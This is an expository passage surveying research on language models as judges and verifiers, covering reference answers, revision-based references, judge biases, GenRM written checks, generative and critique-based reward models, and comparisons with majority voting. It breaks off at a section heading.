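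In one example, the instruction is to put "Happy, Joyful" into the correct word group. Response A is "Happy -> Emotions" and response B is "Emotions", which is better because it covers both words. Without a reference, GPT-4 preferred A. When the reference was its own answer to the instruction, that the words are synonyms, it criticised both responses for missing the point and chose A again. When the reference was the revision, "Emotions", it chose B. The revision is identical to response B, so the model had in effect made its choice while revising.

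Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge on three sets of response pairs. LLMBar, the most adversarial set, includes responses that look polished but don't follow the instruction. Because revising takes an extra call to the model, the researchers also tried a majority vote over three ordinary verdicts.

| Agreement with human preference (%) | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
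| No reference | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| No reference, vote over three verdicts | 81.2 | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 |
| Revision as reference | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 |

The extra computation explains only a small part of the gain. Using the judge's own answer as the reference works best on LLMBar, where one answer is usually clearly right, but makes evaluation worse on AlpacaFarm, whose instructions are more open-ended. Revision helps on all three datasets.

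A judge's score depends more on which model writes the reference than on whether the reference is an answer or a revision. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge, and it averaged 59.9% on the same three sets without references. Using Llama's own answers as references raised the average to 65.1%, and using its revisions raised it to 65.9%. With GPT-4's answers the average was 68.8%, and with GPT-4's revisions it was 70.4%.

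Llama was also slightly more useful as a writer than as a judge. Zhang and colleagues trained it only to revise, then used a vote among several measures of text similarity to decide which response was closer to the revision. This method averaged 61.4%, against 59.9% for Llama as a judge. The advantage came mostly from AlpacaFarm, and the judge was four points better on MT-Bench. Still, the higher average for writing is what we would expect if the argument for using generation is right.

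On RewardBench, revision raised GPT-4o from 91.96% to 93.47% and GPT-4o-mini from 82.45% to 85.63%. Both improved on the harder chat pairs and on reasoning, and lost a little on the easy chat pairs. GPT-4 Turbo stayed at 89.04%, with identical scores on every part of the benchmark, which would be odd for two separate runs and may be a misprint. The gains were larger on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o went from 50.3% to 64.0%. But GPT-4o-mini scored 61.7% there without revision, so GPT-4o's starting point looks unusually low.

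A model has to read a response before revising it, so the reference loses the independence that Zheng and colleagues found so useful. Zhang and colleagues reply that language models learn mostly from good text, so a revision is more likely to keep what is right than what is wrong. If an error survives, they argue, the reference combines one response's error with the other's strengths, and so favours neither. This assumes that the revision picks up the better response's strengths. If it doesn't, the reference is the worse response almost unchanged, and the judge will prefer that response.

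They tested the method on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. GPT-4o wrote the wrong responses, then corrected them using the official solution to make the right ones. As a judge, GPT-4o picked the right response 69.4% of the time with no reference, 60.3% with its own answer as the reference and 70.9% with a revision. The low score with its own answer is partly due to the test's design, because the wrong responses were GPT-4o's own mistakes and a fresh attempt is likely to repeat them. Using a revision improved on judging with no reference by only 1.5 points, and by less for the other two judges tested.

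### When the judge cannot solve the problem

The main objection to generated references is that a judge that cannot solve a problem will write a wrong reference. The GPQA result illustrates this, as Lin and colleagues' earlier results did.

Krumdick and colleagues tested this on 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them with full solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the other 40 came from MT-Bench, with corrected references. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer. They could reason before each verdict, and the researchers used the majority verdict from five attempts. The researchers tested each judge separately with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written solution.

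The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), separately for questions that the judge had answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
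| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge benefited from its own reference answer, but only on questions it could answer. Most of the drops on the right-hand side are within the margin of error, but their direction is consistent. The human solution restored most of the lost agreement, so the judges could compare a response with a solution they were unable to write.

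For GPT-4o, the gain on questions it can answer (0.08) is smaller than the loss on questions it cannot (0.14). If kappa averaged evenly over questions, which is only roughly true, GPT-4o's own references would help overall when it can answer more than about 64% of the questions. It answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so the benefit there would be small. Newer models would answer more of these questions, but developers also want judges for problems at the limit of what current models can do.

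The human references helped mainly because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges. Agreement was 0.69 with human solutions and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with a human solution edited to reach the wrong result. An irrelevant reference therefore had little effect on the judges, but they mostly followed a plausible wrong one, although they sometimes identified the error and overruled it.

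On average, the judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, and using their own references widened the gap.

### Showing the judge the candidate's reasoning

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A judge could read this reasoning as well as the answer, which might help it find where the answer went wrong. But the same model wrote both, so the reasoning will usually support the answer even when the answer is wrong.

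*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested judges on answers with and without the reasoning chain, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. The judge gave no reasoning of its own and replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The results below are for Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. "Accepted" is the share of answers the judge called certain, and "agreement" is how often its verdict matched the truth.

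| Model that answered | Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% correct) | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% correct) | Qwen3-8B | 46.6% | 94.2% | 75.8% | 50.6% |
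| | GPT-4o | 52.8% | 91.6% | 88.0% | 51.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 69.8% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

When a weak model wrote the reasoning chain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to find errors, while Qwen3-8B accepted almost everything. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chain, every judge became much less accurate. GPT-4o judged 88% of the answers correctly when it saw them alone, but did barely better than chance when it also saw this reasoning.

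The same leniency can raise agreement when most answers are correct, as on easy mathematics. When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning, its agreement on GSM8K rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, where 94% of the answers were correct and it accepted 99% of them. On a set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the boiling point of water, into the reasoning chains to find out what the judges were responding to. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. Much of the effect of a reasoning chain therefore comes from how smoothly it reads. A judge that reasons before its verdict might be less affected, but the experiment did not include one.

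### Biases from correct references

A correct reference can also mislead a judge if a bad response resembles it. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 1,056 pairs of responses from 12 kinds of task and had a model write a reference for each. They then told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the worse response so that it shared features of the reference but kept its original meaning.

References improved all six judges on the original pairs, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points, but made all six worse on the altered pairs, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. With a reference, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 69.2% to 74.0% on the original pairs and fell from 59.7% to 58.1% on the altered ones. Most of its drop between the original and altered pairs came from the rewriting, which lowered its score by nearly ten points even with no reference in the prompt. Some of the rewritten responses may also have been better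 than before, in which case the original labels no longer fully apply.

A second experiment gave judges correct references, the official solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and asked them to locate the error in a flawed solution. When Li and colleagues rewrote the flawed solution in the style of the official one, GPT-4o-mini missed 55% of the errors it had found before, compared with 8% for unaltered solutions. When they instead made the flawed solution follow the official method more closely, the reasoning model QwQ-32B missed 47% of the errors it had found before, compared with 11% for unaltered solutions.

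Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable because longer reasoning relies more on the reference, but the evidence for this is mixed. On the altered pairs, references lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and only 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3, but R1 was still more accurate than V3. Rubrics had similar side effects, which also matters for judges that write their own criteria.

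### References in training

These biases could do harm in training, which would reward a policy for producing features that the judge overvalues. The available evidence is more encouraging. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) trained models on judgements made with and without references. Models trained with reference-based judgements scored on average 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard. They also beat models trained to imitate the references, by 20.2 and 17.1 points, so the references helped more when a judge used them than when a model learned to copy them. The results were about as good as those from training with ArmoRM, a scalar reward model that once led RewardBench. But LLM judges grade both tests, and they may share the preferences of the judges used in training.

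Whether a judge should write its own references depends mostly on how often it can solve the problems. If it usually can, a reference written in a separate run helps keep it from accepting a candidate's mistake. Otherwise, errors in the reference are likely to carry over to the verdict, and the judge can't reliably tell which problems it will get wrong. A stronger model can write the references instead, or a person can check them. Checking is practical in training because one verified reference can be used to judge every response the policy writes to that prompt. RevisEval lacks this advantage because each response needs its own unchecked revision, so it suits open-ended prompts better than problems with a single right answer.

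## The GenRM verifiers, which write out a check before scoring

Reference answers help a judge, but a person or a model has to write one for each problem. The alternative is to train the judge to work through every solution itself before it gives a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) does this with GenRM, short for "generative reward model". A verifier assesses whether a solution is correct, and GenRM writes out a check of the solution before scoring it.

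The GenRM results are now dated, since the verifiers checked solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which solved only 73% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The design has stayed relevant longer, and researchers still debate whether it is worth the computation.

### From a single word to an averaged check

In the simplest version, the verifier receives a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", written $I$ below. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next word:

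$$r_{\text{direct}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

The verifier's score is a probability between 0 and 1, so it can rank solutions for best-of-N, though such probabilities have drawbacks as training rewards. The verifier learns by ordinary next-word prediction on equal numbers of correct solutions followed by "Yes" and incorrect ones followed by "No".

Since the model still produces text, the same training run can also teach it to solve problems. GenRM adds the two losses together:

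$$L = L(\text{verifying}) + \lambda \, L(\text{solving})$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the right verdicts, and the second measures how badly it predicts correct solutions to the training problems. The weight $\lambda$ was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for some simpler string puzzles.

The full version, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), first writes a step-by-step check $v$ of the solution, then answers the question. The score becomes $p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I)$.

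A model that samples its text writes a different check each time, and some checks contain mistakes. GenRM-CoT therefore writes $K$ checks and averages their scores:

$$r = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I)$$

Zhang and colleagues used $K = 32$. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. Here is an invented example with four checks of each solution.

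| | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Wrong solution | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

One check of the correct solution reports an error that isn't there, and one check of the wrong solution misses the error. If the verifier drew a single check at random for each solution, the wrong one would score higher 3 times in 16, but averaging the checks ranks the correct one first. Averaging removes only mistakes that vary from one check to the next. If a verifier misreads a problem the same way in most of its checks, the average will also be wrong.

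### Where the training checks came from

A program wrote flawless checks for the string puzzles, while Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks for GSM8K. Gemini first wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems, and the team kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem. Gemini then graded these solutions step by step, and the team kept a check only if its verdict was right.

This filter is weak alone, because a model that guesses will give the right verdict half the time, whatever its check contains. Gemini therefore also received a reference when it wrote the checks, which was another solution that had reached the right answer. This made errors easier to find, and verifiers trained on these checks were significantly better. The program that marked the final answers sometimes rejects correct ones, and some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A second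 filter therefore dropped all of a solution's checks unless more than half of them agreed with the program.

The verifier never receives a reference, in training or afterwards, but it has learned the format. Its checks contain lines headed "Expected Answer", which it fills with its own working, so it in effect solves the problem while checking the candidate.

One problem in the paper shows how this can help. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off for bundling the two. How much does he save? The bundle costs 20 × 0.8 = $16, so his new total is $26 and he saves $34. The candidate solution doesn't account for the word "each" and prices the bundle at 10 × 0.8 = $8, for a total of $18 and a saving of $42.

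The baseline verifier, a scalar reward model trained to classify solutions as right or wrong, scored this solution 0.999. GenRM-CoT recomputed the bundle at $16, marked the step incorrect and answered "No". Its average score over 32 checks was 0.0015.

A verifier can reach the right verdict through a faulty check. In another problem, John was twice Jim's age when Digimon came out 20 years ago, and John is now 28. The candidate solution subtracts the 20 years twice and gives Jim's current age as 44 instead of 24. GenRM-CoT marked the faulty subtraction as correct and blamed the last line instead, but still gave the right verdict, "No". A filter based only on verdicts would keep this check as training data.

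### What the written check added

On GSM8K, choosing the best of 16 solutions with GenRM-CoT raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, choosing from 32 solutions raised it from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. On the two string puzzles, joining the last letters of words and sorting words alphabetically, the average rose from 5% to 45.3%. The verifier had trained on lists of two to four words and was tested on longer ones.

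In each case the lower figure is for a single solution with no selection, so the gain comes from both drawing many solutions and choosing well among them. The results on mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, separate these two effects. All the verifiers here had trained on grade-school problems.

| MMLU subject | One solution | Best-of-N, classifier | Best-of-N, GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
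| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

An ordinary classifier provides most of the improvement. The written check adds 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder subjects. The last two subjects have only 100 questions each, so the gain there is about three questions.

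Two other comparisons help explain the gain. The direct version of GenRM, which answers "Yes" or "No" without writing a check, did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so keeping the layer that produces text helps little unless the model uses it to write something. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to act as a judge with 32 votes, did worse than the much smaller Gemma models trained on checks it had written. Gemini had a reference when it wrote those checks but not when it acted as a judge.

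### Whether learning to solve helps a model to verify

If generation and evaluation draw on the same ability, practice at solving problems should make a model a better verifier. This can be tested directly with GenRM's joint loss, because setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the solutions from training and leaves only the verification data. Zhang and colleagues found that including the solutions improved verification on every task, both with and without written checks. Too large a share of solutions made verification worse, and a weight of about 1/4 worked best on GSM8K. Adding written checks to a solver's training also made it more likely that at least one of its sampled solutions would be correct, especially on the string puzzles, where the checks had no errors.

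This is some of the most direct evidence that generation helps evaluation, but it supports a fairly modest claim. The verifier trained with solutions may have improved because it learned to generate them, or only because it was trained on more correct mathematics of the kind it had to judge than the models trained without them. A fairer control would replace the solutions with an equal amount of extra verification data.

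Later work with reinforcement learning found less transfer from solving to verifying. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 either only to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. Each model then judged solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Accuracy as a judge | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
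|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems made one model a better judge, made another worse, and left the third almost unchanged. The smallest model gained little solving ability that could carry over to judging, since its majority-voting score on MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) rose only from 52.2% to 54.2%. The 7B model's judging improved nearly as much as when it trained as a judge.

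Transfer from verifying to solving looks stronger. Models trained only as verifiers solved about as many problems as those trained as solvers (38.4% against 38.9% for the 7B model, averaged over six tests), and the 7B verifier used about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training beat solving-only training at all three sizes, averaging 40.3% for the 7B model. *V1* (2026) likewise reports that training a model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions produces a stronger solver than training on solving alone.

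These results don't contradict GenRM's, because GenRM added solutions to verification training and never tested training on solutions alone. Together, the results suggest that training a verifier on solutions is useful alongside verification training but is a poor substitute for it.

### Judges trained on their own reasoning

GenRM needs a reference solution to make its training checks, which limits it to problems with known answers. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), developed at the same time, uses a similar design but needs only ordinary preference pairs. Its judge, Llama 3.1 8B, reasons in writing about two responses and then names the better one.

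They adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which the judge reasons about each training pair, trains on the reasoning that led to the right verdict, and repeats the cycle. This didn't help on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a large set of general instructions, where the trained judge agreed with the labels 67.4% of the time, against 67.8% for the untrained one. This is probably because a lot of bad reasoning still reaches the right verdict when there are only two to choose from, which also made GenRM's first filter weak.

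The version that worked also used the failures. For each pair, it set a piece of reasoning that had led to the right verdict ($w$) against one that had led to the wrong verdict ($l$), and trained the judge with direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the judge in training gives to a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but it replaces the score with how much more likely the text has become since training began. The loss falls as the successful reasoning gains probability relative to the failed reasoning.

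This judge scored 73.9% on UltraFeedback, level with a scalar reward model and an answer-only judge trained on the same labels. It did better on unfamiliar data, most clearly when it was trained on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and tested on the reasoning part of RewardBench.

| Evaluator, all from Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench, reasoning |
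|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | about 94% | below 50% |
| Answer-only judge, trained | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning judge, untrained | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning judge, trained with DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The scalar model did as well as any other on familiar pairs but worse than guessing on unfamiliar ones. Both models without reasoning scored below the untrained judge on the unfamiliar pairs, so they had apparently learned features of UltraInteract that don't carry over. The reasoning judge lost only three points. But these models were trained on narrow data, and the Skywork scalar models, which were trained on millions of varied pairs, do very well on unfamiliar tests.

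Part of the reasoning judge's advantage also comes from voting, because each of its results is a majority vote over 32 samples. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 81.9% on RewardBench overall, against 78.9% for the answer-only judge. Voting added 3.8 points, so with one sample per verdict the reasoning judge would have done no better than the answer-only judge. On the UltraInteract comparison, however, the gap is too large for voting to explain.

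The source of the reasoning also mattered. Judges trained to imitate GPT-4's reasoning scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, below the untrained judge on both. Training first on GPT-4's reasoning and then on the judge's own for two more rounds raised these scores to 71.7% and 78.3%. Mahan and colleagues also gave the model the correct verdict and asked it to write reasoning that led there. Judges trained on this reasoning did well on familiar pairs but poorly on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that this reasoning was too unlike what the judge would write unprompted. GenRM's reference-guided checks did not have this problem, perhaps because a worked solution helps a model find an error, while a verdict alone only gives it a conclusion to justify.

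### Checking against sampling more answers

GenRM-CoT matched the classifier's best-of-32 result on MATH with about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. But it wrote 32 checks of each solution, so it generated about 160 checks to avoid generating 27 solutions. The same computation could have been used to solve the problem many more times and take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency or majority voting, which needs no evaluator.

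Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made the comparison at equal computation. If one model writes $S$ solutions and $V$ checks of each, and a check is $c$ times as long as a solution, the total cost measured in solutions is

$$C = S(1 + cV)$$

The trained verifiers could write checks up to twice as long as a solution, so $c = 2$. Eight solutions with 32 checks each then take 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 times the compute of one solution, enough to generate 520 solutions and take a vote instead.

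With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, voting did better at small compute budgets, and the verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match it. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The verifier did better beyond that point, but beating the best voting result by 3.8% took 128 times the computation. The test had 128 problems, so the gain was at most about five problems. The budget at which the verifier overtook voting varied a good deal between set-ups.

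| Model and verifier | Test | Computation needed to match voting | Computation for the largest gain reported | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | score nearly doubled |

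Checks helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. A trained verifier matched the accuracy of a prompted one with up to 16 times less computation, so better verifiers should reduce the computation needed for checking to outperform voting.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, $C$, between solutions and checks. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, so with ten times the compute, a developer should draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and write about 2.5 times as many checks of each. GenRM's fixed 32 checks per solution would be wasteful with only a few solutions.

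Voting and scalar verifiers are both alternatives to written checks. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared written checks with a scalar verifier on AIME 2025. Writing 32 solutions to a problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the scalar verifier added 2% to that total, while writing one check for each solution added more than 150%. Much of this difference is due to size, because the scalar verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the verifier that wrote checks had 32 billion.

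The scalar verifier performed poorly when used alone. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 solutions gave 60.8%, against 66.6% for an unweighted vote. The scores were more useful for weighting the vote, with each answer's total being the sum of the scores of the solutions that reached it. That gave 68.8%, and a variant that penalizes rare answers gave 69.1%. These combinations beat written checks when total compute was below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the amount needed for 35 solutions. Above that, two written checks per solution did better.

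Written checks can also weight a vote among solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that on MATH, a vote weighted by their classifier needed 2.5 times as many solutions as one weighted by GenRM-CoT to reach the same accuracy. On GSM8K, weighting the vote raised accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.5%.

### Replies from 2026

A stronger checker changes the comparison. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four solutions to each problem from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. When the answers disagreed, a checker read one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and chose one in a single call. The checker was either the solver or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model. The checker either reasoned freely or filled in a form listing each fact and condition that a solution relied on.

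| Share of problems solved | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks itself, structured form | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Stronger checker, structured form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Stronger checker, free reasoning | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect choice among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had answered correctly when the set was built, but the gains were similar on the unaltered half.

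Agrawal and colleagues use a calculation to explain why self-checking failed. On a GSM8K development set, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1), and an answer with one vote was correct 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11 to 1). Overturning a 3–1 vote is therefore justified only if the checker is about 32 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. A solver checking itself was only 1.6 times as likely to do so. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Most of the votes it overturned were closer than 3–1, so overturning them required much weaker evidence.

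Structuring the check was meant to tie the checker to specific, testable claims, but it made the checker too strict. It approved 86.7% of correct answers on GSM8K but only 25.0% on JEEBench, and at most 5.2% of wrong answers on any of the tests. Zhou and colleagues had found something similar without a structured check. As problems got harder, judges recognised fewer correct solutions, while their ability to reject wrong ones followed no clear trend.

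These findings don't overturn Singhi's result, because Agrawal and colleagues did not run the comparison at equal computation. The free-reasoning checker increased the number of tokens by 21 to 69%, and a token from gpt-oss-120b may take more or less computation than one from the solver. They argue that extra votes would not have caught up, since the fourth solution had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, and this seems right. A more serious gap is that they never had gpt-oss-120b answer the unaltered problems itself. A developer who can run the larger model could do that, and it might beat every method in the table.

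Other comparisons from 2026 mostly favour sampling when the checker is no stronger than the solver. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that repeated sampling beat two well-known methods of self-criticism when both used the same number of tokens, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines to. It wrote 44,761 tokens per problem, enough for eight or nine attempts at solving it. Of the answers it certified, 87.6% were correct, compared with 82.9% of those accepted by a vote over eight attempts. The vote accepted 35 answers, so the difference amounts to fewer than two answers.

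Voting picks the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, more samples only make the error more certain. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which tested small models on hard science questions, a vote over 64 samples raised a Qwen model's accuracy only from 34.2% to 36.9%. A good verifier can help most on problems like these, where the model gives the right answer but less often than a wrong one.

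Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It can't choose among essays or proofs, so the alternative to a written check for these is a scalar reward model or a single unselected answer. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, used up to millions of tokens to judge proofs, and got the best results by combining verdicts on single proofs with direct comparisons between them. Reinforcement learning improved their judges' scores on proofs but not their precision on final answers. The researchers take this as a sign that judges often reward a proof's style or procedure more than its validity.

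### Written checks as training rewards

Zhang and colleagues used GenRM only to choose among finished solutions and left reinforcement learning to later work. Developers have since used the idea in training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters that was trained with rewards from a generative reward model on tasks that no program can check. The reward model reasons about a response, compares it with a fixed reference response, and outputs its confidence that the new response is better.

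That team also dealt with the problem in the Digimon example. While training the judge, they used a second model to check its reasoning and lower its reward when it reached the right verdict by flawed logic. Adding this second model improved results by 0.5 to 3% on every benchmark in a comparison over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The gain is small and comes from the developer's own internal tests, but it was measured in the trained policy, and it suggests that the soundness of a written check matters even when the verdict is right.

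## Reward models that write a critique and then give a number

GenRM's score is the probability of the word "Yes", which suits questions that have a right answer. It suits preferences less well, because people may prefer one of two pieces of advice even when both deserve a "Yes". Hybrid reward models address this by having both a text output layer and a scalar one. The text layer writes a critique of the response, and the scalar layer then computes a score from the prompt, response and critique.

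The hybrid gives fine-grained scores that rarely tie, as a scalar reward model does, and it learns from ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It also writes a critique before scoring, as an LLM judge does. This makes it possible to average scores over several critiques, but generating each critique takes extra compute.

In the simplest version, a separate language model writes the critique. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested this with critiques from models of varying strength. A scalar model built on LLaMA 7B scored 54.5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench without critiques and 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. Critiques from the small LLaMA 2 7B Chat lowered its score to 43.1%. A 35B scalar model improved even with the weak model's critiques, from 71.8% to 73.9%.

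### Critique-out-Loud

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the reward model write the critiques itself. They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B then chose the better one and wrote a critique of each. Training had three stages:

1. The base model learns to imitate the 405B model's critiques.
2. It writes its own critiques of all the responses, and these replace the 405B model's critiques in the training data.
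3. The researchers add a scalar layer and train the whole model on the new data.

The loss in the last stage has two parts:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, c^+) - r(x, y^-, c^-)\big) + \lambda \, L(\text{critiques})$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, with each score $r$ now depending on the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and the critique $c$. The second part measures how badly the model predicts the critiques, and keeps the model able to write them while it learns to score.

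The second stage replaces the strong model's critiques with the reward model's own weaker ones, because the scalar layer will receive only those in use and has to learn from critiques of that quality. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scalar layer on the 405B model's critiques instead, the win rate of best-of-16 answers on Arena-Hard fell by 3.3 percentage points for the 8B reward model and 1.6 for the 70B one. The full method had beaten a plain scalar model, which writes no critiques, by only 1.8 and 0.9 points on the same test, so without the second stage it would have done worse than the plain model.

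On RewardBench, the gains over a plain scalar model were larger: 4.7 points for the 8B model and 5.8 for the 70B. The largest gain from averaging the score over several critiques was 0.7 points, on reasoning tasks. Mahan and colleagues' judge gained more from voting, perhaps because its single verdicts are much coarser than a scalar score.

The comparison somewhat favors the hybrid. Both it and the plain scalar model learned which response the 405B model preferred, but the hybrid also learned from two detailed critiques of each pair. Some of its gain may come from this extra training rather than from writing a critique at scoring time.

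### Critiques without a stronger teacher

A developer who already has the strongest available model can't get training critiques from a better one. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model on its own critiques. The model wrote several critiques of each response, each ending in a grade from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a preference pair only if the preferred response had the higher average grade. The model then either summarised the remaining critiques of a response into new ones, or graded the critiques and kept the best.

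A model benefits from several passes over varied critiques, but the scalar layer that produces its score tends to overfit after one pass over the preference data. Yu and colleagues therefore train on critiques alone until the last pass, when they steadily shift weight towards the preference loss.

The reported accuracy is 3.7 to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and LLM judges. The critiques also helped a model correct its own mistakes, raising its accuracy on reasoning problems by 2.5 to 3.2%. Like GenRM's first filter, this filter can keep critiques that reach a suitable grade through faulty reasoning. It also discards the pairs that the model cannot yet judge, which may be the ones the model most needs to learn from.

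### Training the critique to help the score

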